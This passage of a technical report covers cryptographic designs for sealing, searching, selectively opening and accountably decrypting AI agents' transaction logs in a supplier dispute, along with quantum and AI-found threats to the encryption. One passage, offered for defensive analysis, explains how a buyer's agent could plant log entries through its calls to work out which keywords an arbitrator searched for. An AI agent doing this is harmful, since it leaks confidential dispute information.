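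To open two entries with the random numbers r₁ and r₂, the custodians return a single group element with the exponent r₁τ + r₂τ². The recipient pairs it with the public value for τ², which gives the exponent r₁τ³ + r₂τ⁴, then computes the r₂τ⁴ part from public values and removes it to get the first entry's mask. To get the second entry's mask, the recipient pairs the element with the public value for τ, which gives r₁τ² + r₂τ³, and removes the r₁τ² part. The recipient cannot compute the mask of an entry that the custodians left out, because that entry contributes nothing to the group element.

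Opening 512 entries this way takes about 0.6 seconds on one processor core. Opening 20 million would take six and a half hours, and the custodians would send 7.5 MB instead of 7.7 GB. But each custodian has to keep a share of every power of τ up to the largest set, which is 512 numbers instead of one, and resharing has to replace them all. Like TDH2's original proof, the security proof leaves out attackers who choose their custodians later. Other batched schemes make different assumptions. *Threshold Batched Identity-Based Encryption from Pairings in the Plain Model* (Gong, Waters and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that does without the idealised attacker assumed in the 2024 scheme, and *Threshold Batch Identity-based Encryption without Epochs* (Boneh, Laufer and Tas, 2025) describes schemes built from lattices.

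### Finding entries without reading them all

All these methods require the arbitrator to know which entries to open. The buyer knows its order number but not which of the 1,024 entries contain it, and opening them all would defeat the purpose of sealing them. Relying on the seller to search its own copy would create the same problem the publishers had with OpenAI.

In 2004, Waters, Balfanz and colleagues, in *Building an Encrypted and Searchable Audit Log*, presented a log of database queries that an investigator could search by keyword while it stayed encrypted. Their method uses identity-based encryption, with keywords as labels:

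1. The seller chooses keywords for entry 702, such as "order: 5518", "item: 7714" and "action: change quantity".
2. For each keyword, it encrypts a fixed marker and the entry's symmetric key, using the keyword as the label. It stores the results with the entry as tags.
3. If the arbitrator approves a search for order 5518, the custodians issue the key for that keyword, called a trapdoor.
4. The arbitrator tries the trapdoor on every tag. If the result begins with the marker, the entry matches, and the rest of the result is the key that opens it.

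Without a trapdoor, the tags reveal nothing about the keywords, and a trapdoor for one keyword doesn't help with another. Waters and colleagues also considered a faster version with symmetric keys, but anyone who broke into the logging server could have made trapdoors for its entries. In the version that uses keywords as labels, the server holds no secrets. A single escrow agent issued the trapdoors in their design, but a trapdoor is the same kind of signature as the label keys above, so four of seven custodians can issue one jointly.

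Testing one entry took 81 milliseconds on a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4, or 83 seconds for the pump records. Most of the work is computing one pairing per entry. BTX's final opening step, which also takes one pairing per entry, runs in 0.17 milliseconds on a recent server, so the same search would now take about a fifth of a second.

Good keywords matter more than speed, because every false match may expose an unrelated entry. In a test by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a text search of a plain log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A lookup in a dedicated field returned only the correct entry. Sealers should therefore take keywords from structured fields, such as the order number and the type of action, not from free text.

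Waters and colleagues describe a variant in which finding an entry doesn't let the investigator read it. The tags contain only the marker, and the sealer encrypts the entry's key separately, so the investigator has to ask for each match to be opened. This takes an extra round, but it is clearly the better design for disputes, because otherwise a trapdoor for "item: 7714" would open every entry about these pumps at once.

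Like any label key, a trapdoor also works on entries the seller hasn't written yet. *Time-Scoped Searching of Encrypted Audit Logs* (Davis, Monrose and Reiter, 2004) adds a separate key for each period, so an investigator needs both the keyword's trapdoor and the keys for the permitted dates. An investigator with the trapdoor for order 5518 and only March's keys would then be unable to search April's entries.

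### What the matches give away

Someone who can't read the entries can still learn a lot from which ones match a trapdoor. With a trapdoor for "action: cancel order", a competitor could count the buyer's cancellations day by day. Anyone who has a trapdoor can also work out its keyword by encrypting guesses and testing them. Custodians should therefore encrypt trapdoors to the arbitrator, as they would any other key. Waters and colleagues suggest speeding up searches with one shared index for each block of entries, but anyone can tell from the lengths of the index's encrypted lists how often the block's keywords occur.

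Most research on such leaks concerns cloud storage, where the server runs the search and sees which documents match. In 2012, Islam, Kuzu and Kantarcioglu identified about 80% of the keywords searched for in a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. They assumed that the attacker already knew some of the searches and how often pairs of keywords occur together. Cash and colleagues found in 2015 that the attack worked well only if the attacker knew nearly all the emails beforehand.

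An attacker who can add documents doesn't need such knowledge, as Zhang, Katz and Papamanthou showed in 2016. Suppose there are 1,024 possible keywords, each numbered with ten binary digits. The attacker plants ten documents, the first containing every keyword whose first digit is 1, the second every keyword whose second digit is 1, and so on. When someone searches for a keyword, each planted document matches only if the corresponding digit is 1, so the attacker can identify the keyword with certainty from which ones match.

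This attack could carry over to agent records, because the buyer's agent can plant entries by making calls. The arbitrator searches a downloaded copy of the log, so nobody else sees the search. But if the arbitrator then asks to open all the matches, anyone who sees the requests learns which planted entries matched. If the seller allowed only sixteen keywords per entry, an attacker would have to plant at least 64 entries instead of ten. Later searchable schemes with "forward privacy" stop old search keys from matching new entries, so an attacker can't plant entries after a search and test the same key on them. Davis and colleagues' period keys have much the same effect once a period is over. Other defences pad the results with dummy matches, but with sealed records the custodians would have to open the dummies too.

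### Showing one field of an entry

Entry 702 may contain a delivery address, a contact's name and a discount code as well as the quantity. If the commitment is one hash over the whole record, the lawyers can't check the figure of 400 without receiving everything else in it.

The two agent systems from 2026 that limit disclosure most both have this problem. The Agent Flight Recorder encrypts all the details of an event under one key and commits to them with one hash. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* distinguishes between fields, but only before the record reaches the ledger. Fields that a policy may need and that identify nobody pass through unchanged. Identifying fields pass only in reduced form, such as the domain of an email address, and free text such as a subject line doesn't pass at all. Of 19 fields in five types of action, eight never leave the agent's environment in their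 original form. But the ledger's commitment is a single hash of all the original values, so verifying one value later requires the others as well. The published formula also has no salt to prevent someone from guessing the values.

Separate commitments solve this. Suppose entry 702 has eight fields. The seller gives each field its own salt and computes

cᵢ = H(sᵢ ‖ nameᵢ ‖ valueᵢ)

It then publishes c = H(c₁ ‖ c₂ ‖ … ‖ c₈) as the commitment to the entry. To show only the quantity, the arbitrator hands over the field's name, the value 400, its salt and the other seven hashes, which together take little more than 256 bytes. The lawyers recompute c and compare it with the published value. Including the name prevents anyone from passing off a price of 400 as a quantity. Eight salts per entry add about 260 KB for the whole month. SD-JWT, an internet standard for digital credentials, uses salted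 hashes in a similar way so that people can show their age without revealing their address.

The arbitrator still reads the whole entry before sharing part of it. If even the arbitrator shouldn't see a field, such as a patient's name, the sealer has to encrypt that field with a separate key, and the order has to list fields as well as entries.

Withholding a whole field is safer than cleaning up its text, as an incident in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* shows. The paper's system was supposed to remove identifiers from file paths. It recognised plain numbers and some standard formats, but missed "patient-record-778812" because the number was part of a longer name. A test caught the mistake by searching the complete output for the known identifier. The developers then dropped the last part of every path instead of trying to recognise more formats. An arbitrator who has to pass on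 free text could search it the same way for the names of everyone the case isn't about.

### When three true entries mislead

Opening too few entries can lead an arbitrator to rule for the wrong side, even when every opened entry is genuine. Suppose the only entries opened are 310 and 311, which show a quote and an order for 40 pumps, and 702, which shows the buyer's agent changing the quantity to 400. An arbitrator who read only these would probably rule for the seller. Two entries that stayed sealed suggest that the agent was only trying to get a price. In entry 690, it asked what 400 pumps would cost, and the seller's system replied that it gives prices only for quantities entered in an order. In entry 716, the agent tried to change the quantity back to 40 and got an error.

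US courts handle such cases under Federal Rule of Evidence 106. If one side introduces part of a statement, the other can require any further part that fairness calls for. The buyer can use such a rule only if it knows that entries 690 and 716 exist, and it may not know this if its own logs are incomplete.

Consecutive numbers show that 390 entries lie between 311 and 702, but not which of them belong to the disputed order. The seller could also number the entries within each order. If entry 311 were numbered as the second entry for order 5518 and entry 702 as the fifth, the arbitrator would know that two others came between them. These numbers don't reveal later entries such as 716, so the arbitrator also needs the total number of entries for the order.

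Davis and colleagues link entries so that an investigator can tell if a matching entry is missing. For each of its keywords, an entry contains an encrypted pointer to the previous entry with the same keyword. The pointer is that entry's hash, which lets the investigator find the entry, decrypt it and check that nobody has changed it. At the end of each period, the logging server signs a summary that points to the latest entry for every keyword used in the period. An investigator starts there and follows the pointers back, and if someone has removed an entry, the chain breaks. Following the pointers is also faster than testing every entry. In tests modelled on a log of about 27,000 security alerts, searches for keywords found in fewer than 1% of entries needed about a fortieth as many decryptions as Waters and colleagues' index would.

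This guarantee covers only entries written while the server was honest. Davis and colleagues worry about an intruder who breaks in later, but in the pump case the seller runs the server and could leave the tag "order: 5518" off entry 716 from the start. The buyer's agent can prevent this if the seller gives it the encryption randomness at the time of the call, because it can then recompute the tags as well as the ciphertext. If the agent didn't check, the missing tag is discovered only if somebody opens entry 716 for another reason. The arbitrator should then count the missing tag against the seller, just like an unreadable ciphertext.

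A neutral reader can look at the surrounding entries without passing them all on to the other side. For the pumps, the arbitrator could do this in stages:

1. The custodians issue a trapdoor for order 5518, limited to March. The arbitrator finds seven matches, including 690 and 716, but can't read them yet.
2. The arbitrator tells both sides the seven numbers. Each side may ask for other entries and has to give reasons.
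3. The custodians open the seven entries to the arbitrator alone. That is within the limit of ten a month.
4. The arbitrator passes on the relevant fields of the entries that bear on the claim, with a list of the entries withheld and a short reason for each.
5. If one side objects to the list, the deputy arbitrator reads the withheld entries and decides.

The arbitrator sees four entries that nobody asked for. This loses some privacy, but far less than opening the whole month's entries would. Something in a withheld entry, such as the lowest price the seller would have accepted, may also influence the arbitrator. If that could matter, the deputy can do the reading in step 3, and the arbitrator sees only what the deputy passes on. The arbitrator then can't hear objections to the list fairly without reading the same material, so a third person has to take over step 5.

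## Making every opening visible

In the pump dispute, the custodians opened seven entries to the arbitrator, the three disputed ones and four more about the same order. The buyer and the seller can't tell whether the custodians also opened an eighth, such as entry 703, because decrypting a copy of an entry changes neither the public log nor the ciphertext.

*Making Decryption Accountable* (Ryan, 2017) starts with an arrangement between Ryan and his parents. As a teenager, he wanted to go out in the evening without telling them where, and they wanted something to give the police if he didn't come back. He left his plans with them in a sealed envelope. If he came home on time, he could take it back and check that nobody had opened it.

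A sealed paper envelope shows whether it has been opened because there is only one envelope and opening it leaves a mark. A ciphertext is a string of bits that anyone can copy. Anyone with the key and a copy can decrypt it on their own computer without being detected, however good the encryption is. Ryan concludes that the key has to sit in a device that controls its use. The buyer and the seller therefore have to trust a key-holder to decrypt only after the request appears in a public log. In a dispute-only system, the custodians have this job.

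Ryan's parents also had no other copy of his plans, but the seller may keep a readable copy of entry 702, and no log will show who reads that copy.

### Log first, decrypt afterwards

Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023), in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)*, describe a minimal protocol for this, called transparent decryption. Each custodian is an automatic program that stores just three things: its key share, a signing key, and the latest root of the log it has seen. Suppose openings have a log of their own, and custodian 1 last saw it with 512 entries. To open entry 702:

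1. The arbitrator adds a request for the entry's ciphertext to the log, as number 513.
2. The log operator supplies the new root, a proof that the request is present under it, and a proof that the new log extends the one custodian 1 last saw.
3. Custodian 1 checks both proofs. If either fails, it does nothing.
4. If both are valid, it computes its decryption share and stores the new root in place of the old one.

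The buyer can find out whether anyone has opened its records. It sends custodian 1 a fresh random number, and the custodian signs that number together with its stored root. The buyer checks that this root belongs to the same log it reads, then searches the log for its own ciphertexts. Without the random number, someone could replay an answer that the custodian signed before the opening. Ryan also suggests using the date and the day's closing value of a stock exchange instead, which nobody can predict, so that one signature a day serves everyone.

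If the buyer gets no answer, or can't read the log, it should assume that someone has opened its records.

The protocol answers any request in the log, whoever made it. Ryan leaves rules about who may make requests to be added on top. For the pumps, the release condition provides those rules, and each custodian would check it before computing a share in step 4.

### What ProVerif proved

Cheval and colleagues checked the protocol with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols. It lets the attacker control the network and run the protocol any number of times, but treats the encryption as unbreakable. They proved that if an honest person encrypts a secret and someone else later learns it, the honest person will find the decryption request in the log, provided they can then read the log and its proofs are valid.

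ProVerif often ran forever on direct models of Merkle trees, because the trees are recursive. Cheval and colleagues therefore listed seven properties that any such log should have, such as that an entry stays present as the log grows. They proved separately that Merkle trees have these properties, and used them as assumptions in ProVerif. The models then ran in a couple of seconds. Earlier formal analyses had treated the log as a plain list or used placeholders for its proofs.

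Nobody has to trust the log operator, because in the model the attacker runs the log. But the custodians have to follow the protocol exactly, and the model gives the whole key to one custodian instead of splitting it.

Applying the result to a 4-of-7 committee takes a further argument. An opening needs decryption shares from four custodians, and each honest one that supplied a share has the request under its stored root. The opening stays hidden from the buyer only if all four are dishonest or unable to answer. If all seven custodians answer and their roots fit the buyer's log, hiding an opening would require four dishonest custodians. If one doesn't answer, three dishonest custodians are enough, because the silent one could have supplied the fourth share. The buyer should therefore ask all seven and be more concerned the more of them fail to answer.

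### Catching violators without framing the honest

Finding a request in a log is only useful if somebody can be held to account for it. *Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical*, by Li, Li and colleagues, defines this accountability with two guarantees. Non-repudiation means that someone who decrypts against the agreed policy has only a negligible chance of escaping punishment. Non-frameability means that nobody can get an honest decryptor punished, even by acting as both the person who encrypted the data and the judge. In the pump dispute, non-frameability would protect the arbitrator from a seller who logs a false request in the arbitrator's name, because the arbitrator signs every genuine request.

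Both guarantees depend on the evidence matching what happened. A decryptor working alone could record nothing, so Li and colleagues add a trustee that hands out keys and evidence together. In PORTEX, their system, the trustee's key generator runs in an Intel SGX enclave. The sender encrypts each message with identity-based encryption, using the recipient's name and a fresh serial number as the label. The recipient learns the serial number only when the message arrives, so it can't collect keys in advance and must request one for each message. The enclave issues the key only after checking that the signed request is in the log and that no earlier entries have been changed or removed.

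PORTEX issues a key without first checking the policy. In one of its examples, a dentist who needs a patient's file in an emergency gets the key at once, and an auditor compares the log with the policy later. That makes sense where a delay could be fatal. Custodians of commercial records should check the policy first, because disclosing a price can't be undone and the buyer can usually wait ten days.

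The enclave issues only part of each key. The recipient picks two secret random numbers and sends a commitment to them, the enclave works the commitment into its part, and the recipient uses the numbers to finish the key. Under the equations Li and colleagues publish, an attacker who takes over the enclave can still read the messages, although they say the design prevents this. The enclave's master secret is *x*, and the matching public value is X = gˣ. A ciphertext contains Xˢ for a random *s*, and the message multiplied by the mask e(g, Y)ˢ, where *Y* is public. Anyone who has *x* can raise Xˢ to the power 1/x to get gˢ, and then compute the mask as e(gˢ, Y), without the recipient's secret numbers. The published security proof doesn't cover this attack, because it covers only an attacker who tries to rebuild the recipient's own key. A stolen master secret therefore opens everything, as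 it does in other designs that keep the whole key in one enclave.

The split helps expose a dishonest enclave. Each recipient's finished key depends on a number that the enclave never learns. If a second working key for the same message contains a different number, that key must have been made with the enclave's secret.

Li and colleagues also propose inspectors who pose as ordinary users. An inspector requests a key, then checks that the key works and that the log contains the request. This catches an enclave that answers a request without logging it, or logs one without answering it. If the enclave makes a key in secret, an inspector can discover this only by coming across that key, which Li and colleagues admit is a matter of luck. An attacker who computes the mask directly never makes a key, so inspectors have no key to find.

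The paper reports that with 300,000 entries in the log, a decryption takes about 5.5 milliseconds, identifying a violator takes 69, and detecting a compromised enclave takes 4.3. But the times listed for the separate steps, from the request to the plaintext, add up to about 67 milliseconds, mostly for signatures, encrypted messages and log proofs, so the 5.5 milliseconds must leave out much of that work. Either speed is more than enough for the seven records in the pump dispute.

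### What an opening entry should contain

PORTEX logs the requester's identity, the serial number, the time and a signature. The pump dispute also needs the reason for the opening, who can read the result, and what came of it. That takes two entries, one before any custodian answers and one afterwards:

```
Opening 513
    ciphertext   hash of entry 702's ciphertext
    order        hash of the release order
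    reader       the arbitrator's one-time public key
    time         14 April, 09:12
    signature    the arbitrator's

Result 514
    opening      513
    answered by  custodians 1, 3, 4 and 6
    shares       hash of their decryption shares and proofs
    outcome      plaintext matches the commitment
    signature    the arbitrator's
```

The buyer and the seller can search the log for the ciphertext's hash, and the custodians encrypt their shares to the key listed for the reader. The arbitrator could fail to write the second entry, which gives the result, so anyone who finds an opening without a result should assume that somebody has read the record.

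Alshammari and Bahsi point out that the time in a signed checkpoint is only the signer's claim, so someone else needs to corroborate it. They also require the parties to archive old public keys, with the dates when each was valid and any revocations. Otherwise, someone who reviews the opening in five years won't know whether the key that signed entry 513 belonged to the arbitrator on 14 April. Their prototype stores a snapshot of the keys but doesn't manage changes or revocations.

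If the decrypted plaintext matches the published commitment, no further proof is needed. If decryption produces noise, the proofs that come with the decryption shares show whether a custodian or the seller is at fault.

The shares have to stay out of the public log, so entry 514 contains only their hash. If someone disputes the outcome, the arbitrator can show the shares to the deputy, who checks them against the hash. If the record really was noise, the arbitrator can publish the shares, because they expose nothing.

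### One history for everyone

The log's proofs don't stop a dishonest operator from showing the custodians a branch that contains opening 513 and the buyer a branch that doesn't. Users of other logs can exchange and compare the roots they have seen, but Ryan argues that a key-holding device can't reliably take part. The buyer therefore asks the custodians for their signed roots.

The operator can't merge the branches of such a fork later, because once custodian 1 has stored a root from the hidden branch, the public branch no longer extends that root. To hide the fork, the operator would have to maintain both branches permanently and prevent the buyer from ever getting an honest answer from that custodian.

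Witnesses can stop the fork before the opening if custodians accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed. Suppose there are seven witnesses and five must sign. Two branches of the log then need ten signatures between them, so at least three witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness never does. If four had to sign, one dishonest witness could be enough to support a fork. With six, nobody could open anything while two witnesses were offline, so five is probably the best choice. The limits on shared control of custodians should apply to the witnesses too.

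The custodians also need proof that the entry is in the log, not just the operator's promise to add it. In Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for website certificates, a log operator that breaks a promise to include an entry leaves evidence against itself, according to *SoK*, Hicks's (2023) survey of logs used for transparency. That evidence can still limit the damage with certificates, but it comes too late once the custodians have released the plaintext.

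An attacker who steals the log's signing key and several witnesses' keys can still fork the log. *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey* (Möller, 2025) addresses this for Sigsum, a minimal transparency log, with programs for a small open-source USB security device. One program holds the log's signing key and remembers the latest root. It signs a new root only if it receives a valid proof that the log has been extended, and takes about 0.7 seconds to do so. A similar program for witnesses was only an idea when Möller wrote.

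Another of his programs signs a message only after checking that the message is in the log, which takes about 15 seconds. This is close to the device Ryan imagined, except that it signs instead of decrypting. The code that checks Sigsum's proofs is under 1,400 lines of C, plus a standard cryptographic library. The buyer and the seller could afford to have that audited, which is harder with an enclave image that includes an operating system kernel. But the device isn't safe from someone who can physically copy and restore its memory. Möller concedes that such an attacker could reset the log-signing program to an older root and have it sign a second branch.

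### Openings that stay secret for a time

The release condition could let a judge delay notice of an opening for up to 90 days. US courts have long experience with such secrecy, much of it discouraging. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, studied the court orders that make technology companies hand over users' data. In 2016, Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, concerning 57,392 accounts. Judges often keep the orders secret for a limited period and forbid the company to tell the user.

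Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, found that courts often forget to unseal surveillance orders when the sealing period ends, so the secrecy becomes permanent. The people under surveillance can't appeal against an order they don't know about, and the companies that receive the orders have little reason to appeal. Abuse can also go unnoticed. A Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on someone she was romantically interested in.

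Frankle and colleagues propose that the judge post a commitment to each order in a public log, along with the date its secrecy ends. The agency then posts a commitment to its data request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request fits the order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. If linking the request to a particular order would reveal too much, the agency can instead prove that its request fits one of last month's orders, without revealing which one. After the secrecy date passes, anyone can ask for the order and check it against the commitment.

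The custodians could handle delayed notice in the same way. The entry for opening 513 would contain a salted commitment to the ciphertext's hash and the order, along with a date at most 90 days away. The judge who allowed the delay would show the custodians what the commitment contains. The buyer would learn on the first day that a record had been opened, but would have to wait until the date in the entry to learn whether the record was its own.

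The log can record a secret opening without alerting the traders involved only if many pairs of traders share it. If it served just one buyer and one seller, both would know from a single secret entry that their records had been opened. Frankle and colleagues describe the same risk in a district with little crime, where news that a particular judge had approved surveillance might alert a gang. They suggest that the judge sign as an anonymous member of a larger group of judges.

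To keep the notice from being forgotten, the custodians could refuse to answer until the log contains the notice itself in encrypted form. It would be encrypted to the buyer and the seller, then locked until the agreed date with a service such as drand. The buyer and seller could then read it on that date even if the judge had retired. But nobody could extend the delay, however good the reason.

### Publishing only a count

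For some purposes, users only need to know how many records have been opened. Ryan describes a log in which each value stands for one decrypted ciphertext, but nobody can tell which one. Users can count the openings without learning whose records were opened. He credits the method to the accountable escrow system that he, Jia Liu and Liqun Chen published in 2014. That system was meant to let citizens see how much a government decrypts.

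The value can be the hash of a re-encryption, a new ciphertext with the same plaintext. This doesn't suit records sealed with TDH2, because the check that blocks altered ciphertexts would also reject re-encrypted ones. The salted commitments used for delayed notice give the same count if each covers only one record.

If even one committee's count reveals too much, several committees can publish a joint total. Suppose three committees made 3, 0 and 4 secret openings this month. Each splits its number into three random parts that add up to it modulo 100, and sends one part to each of three servers:

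| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| committee A (3) | 41 | 85 | 77 |
| committee B (0) | 12 | 60 | 28 |
| committee C (4) | 90 | 5 | 9 |
| total modulo 100 | 43 | 50 | 14 |

The servers publish their totals, which add up to 107, or 7 modulo 100. A single server's column reveals nothing about any committee's number.

Frankle and colleagues designed a larger version for the US courts, in which every judge sends parts to servers at the twelve regional courts of appeals. Adding up figures from 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds. A version in which all the judges computed together took nearly eight minutes with only 300 judges. They ran all the parties on one computer, so a real network would be slower. Counting how many judges exceeded some number took far longer, tens of minutes in large tests.

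The public can learn from a total whether secret openings are rare or routine, but the buyer can't learn whether its own record was opened. The total also depends on honest reporting, because no one would notice if a committee entered 0 instead of 3. Publishing totals too often is risky too, because if the total rises by one in the week that the police visit the seller, the seller can guess that the two are connected.

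### Openings that leave no trace

None of this detects an opening if four custodians combine their key shares outside the protocol. Cheval and colleagues' proof assumes that custodians don't do this. Frankle and colleagues face the same problem when an agency and a company collude and log nothing. They rely on the judge to ask for the log entries when the agency brings the data to court.

An arbitrator could refuse to consider any sealed record without a log entry for its opening. This would make a secret opening useless as evidence, but it wouldn't deter a competitor who only wants to read the buyer's prices. Enclaves make secret openings harder until someone breaks the enclave, and tracing works only if a sold decoder is found.

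The inspectors in PORTEX suggest another precaution, which is to plant bait. The buyer and the seller could seal a few invented quotes, each with an email address that appears nowhere else. If a message arrives at one of these addresses, somebody has read the quote. The two sides should commit to a list of the invented quotes beforehand, so that no arbitrator mistakes one for a real quote. Bait catches only readers who write to the planted addresses, and a careful competitor would just use the quotes to adjust its prices.

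A properly logged opening can also go unnoticed because nobody checks the log. Hicks cites research on English local authorities, where a requirement to publish data replaced formal audits and accountability weakened. Most people have neither the time nor the training to go through such data.

The log is a Merkle tree that grows from left to right, so there are short proofs that an entry is present but no short proof that one is absent. To confirm that nobody opened entry 703, the buyer must search the whole opening log. If a thousand pairs of traders each open ten records a month and every opening takes a kilobyte, the log grows by 10 MB a month, which a program can search in seconds. The openings would be much harder to find if they were mixed in with those traders' million sealed records.

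A warehouse worker who doesn't know that the records mention him has nothing to search for. He depends on the arbitrator's notice, so the common fund should pay an outside auditor to check that the arbitrator sends it.

The log also doesn't record what happens after a lawful opening. It shows that the arbitrator received entry 702, but not that a lawyer later photographed it for a friend at a rival firm. A hidden mark in each lawyer's copy could identify the source of a leak, but a marked copy would no longer match the commitment. The salt also makes a leak more valuable, because anyone who has the record and the salt can check that the record is genuine. The arbitrator could instead withhold the salt and convince each lawyer with an interactive zero-knowledge proof, which persuades only the person who takes part. A lawyer could then tell the rival firm the price in the record but couldn't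 prove it.

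## Public ciphertexts and future decryption

The opening log restrains only people who need the custodians' help to open an entry. The ciphertext of entry 703 and the custodians' public key, gˣ, are both public. Anyone who could compute *x* from gˣ could open the entry without an order or a decryption share, and no log would show it. A competitor who can't compute *x* today can still copy all the encrypted entries for almost nothing and open them later if computing *x* becomes feasible.

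Cryptographers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose.

The custodians' precautions don't prevent the attacker from decrypting those copies. Resharing leaves the public key unchanged, so the attacker can still calculate the private key from it, even if the custodians destroy their key shares after six months. If the custodians use a new key each month, the attacker has to repeat the calculation for each month.

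In *Harvest Now Decrypt Later*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Mascelli and Rodden (2025) examine the same problem for blockchains, using Bitcoin as their example. They argue that a network's maintainers could protect its security by switching to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Confidential data already on the ledger would stay exposed, however, and they note that few remedies exist. A log of sealed records has more confidential data to lose than Bitcoin, whose transactions are already mostly readable.

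### Old evidence can be protected again, old secrets can't

A large quantum computer could run Shor's algorithm, which finds discrete logarithms and prime factors quickly. That would break the key encapsulation, the public-key step that delivers each record's symmetric key. TDH2, batched decryption and identity-based encryption on curves would all fail. An attacker could also make a trapdoor for any keyword and use it to search the log's encrypted tags. If a record is encrypted so that the arbitrator's future signature opens it, an attacker could forge that signature and open the record.

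The symmetric cipher is much safer. Sealers should use 256-bit keys, because Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum attack, would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find one, which is infeasible. But a strong cipher doesn't help if the attacker gets its key by breaking the curve.

A weakness in the hash function probably wouldn't reveal a record, because the attacker would still have to guess a 32-byte salt. But it might let the seller find a second record that matches an old commitment. The log operator can prevent this by hashing all the commitments again with a stronger function before the old one fails.

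Old signatures can get similar protection. Someone who could forge the seller's signature in 2035 could produce a signed order for 40 pumps dated 2026, but couldn't insert it into a log whose root the witnesses had already signed with a post-quantum algorithm. One such signature, about 3.3 KB with the standard ML-DSA, covers every earlier entry. No similar method protects the secrecy of old records, because encrypting a record again doesn't change the copies other people have.

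### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the timing to three numbers. Let *x* be the number of years a record must stay secret, *y* the number of years until sealers have switched to stronger encryption, and *z* the number of years until an attacker can break the old encryption. Some records will become readable too early if

x + y > z

Suppose agent records must stay secret for ten years, and the seller needs two years from December 2026 to switch to new encryption. The last record sealed under the old encryption must then stay secret until December 2038, 12 years after the switch begins. If an attacker can break the curve eight years after the switch begins, in December 2034, every record sealed under the old encryption since December 2024 becomes readable before its ten years are up. The last of these records stays secret for only six years.

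Switching today would not be enough either, because 10 is still more than 8. Pump prices that matter for three years would be safe, since 3 + 2 is less than 8. But nobody knows *z*, and the first attacker able to break the encryption would have good reason to keep it secret.

### How large a quantum computer the attack needs

Quantum bits, or qubits, are error-prone, so designers combine many physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit. The running time depends mostly on the number of Toffoli gates, a basic operation that takes substantial resources to perform reliably.

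*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) describes circuits that break a 256-bit curve with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or with 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. An earlier design uses only 1,100 logical qubits, but it needs so many gates that it would take far too long to run. *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (2026) gives about five logical qubits per bit, or roughly 1,300 for a 256-bit curve, and cites an estimate of 1,730 for 2,048-bit RSA.

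The number of physical qubits needed depends on the hardware. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) cites a design that would take nine hours with 126,133 cat qubits, which have some built-in protection against errors. The title of *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives a much lower figure for another type of machine.

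These are designs for future machines. Once such a machine works, the attacker needs one successful run to get *x* and can then open each of the 1,024 records almost instantly. If the seller had instead encrypted separate shares to seven custodians' own keys, the attacker would need four runs, only a small obstacle. Pairing curves don't help much either. If the 4.5 logical qubits per bit that Babbush and colleagues report carried over to the 381-bit numbers of BLS12-381, the attack would take about 1,700 logical qubits.

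### Weaknesses found with AI

A mathematical advance could shorten *z* without a quantum computer. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but that the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, and "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

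Anthropic and OpenAI didn't name a cipher or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. Outsiders have guessed which ciphers are affected, but the companies have confirmed none of the guesses. Three US agencies, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, said that recent AI advances don't present an "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned.

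A custodian therefore can't tell whether these findings affect the records in its log. If they do, they affect the oldest records as much as the newest. The assurance of no immediate threat is also less useful for a record that must stay secret until 2036 than for a payment that clears tomorrow.

AI models have also found weaknesses that their developers published. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and a faster attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher. The shortened version has seven rounds, compared with ten in full AES-128, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Neither attack affects systems in use.

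In November 2026, Anthropic released results on lattices, the grids of points behind most post-quantum encryption. ML-KEM, NIST's standard for post-quantum key encapsulation, uses lattices with extra algebraic structure to save space, and the results include a new quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers called CIRG, concludes that the new attack is far slower against ML-KEM than older attacks, which are themselves impractical. Breaking even the smallest version of ML-KEM with the new attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

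The new algorithm gains its advantage as the structured blocks grow. ML-KEM always uses blocks of size 256 and adds more of them for higher security. Keegan Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack needs blocks vastly larger than any in the standards. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. CIRG reports no better attack on lattices without this structure, and some new evidence of their security.

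CIRG expects the attack to improve, and advises users to choose the highest security level they can support, combine different kinds of encryption, and design systems whose ciphers can be replaced quickly. Replacing a cipher does not protect ciphertexts that are already public, so a sealed log depends more on the other two precautions.

### Official deadlines

The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, requires US federal agencies' most important systems, excluding national security systems, to use post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. The previous deadline was 2035, according to the law firm Skadden (2026). The order also calls for a proposed rule that would require certain federal contractors to comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030.

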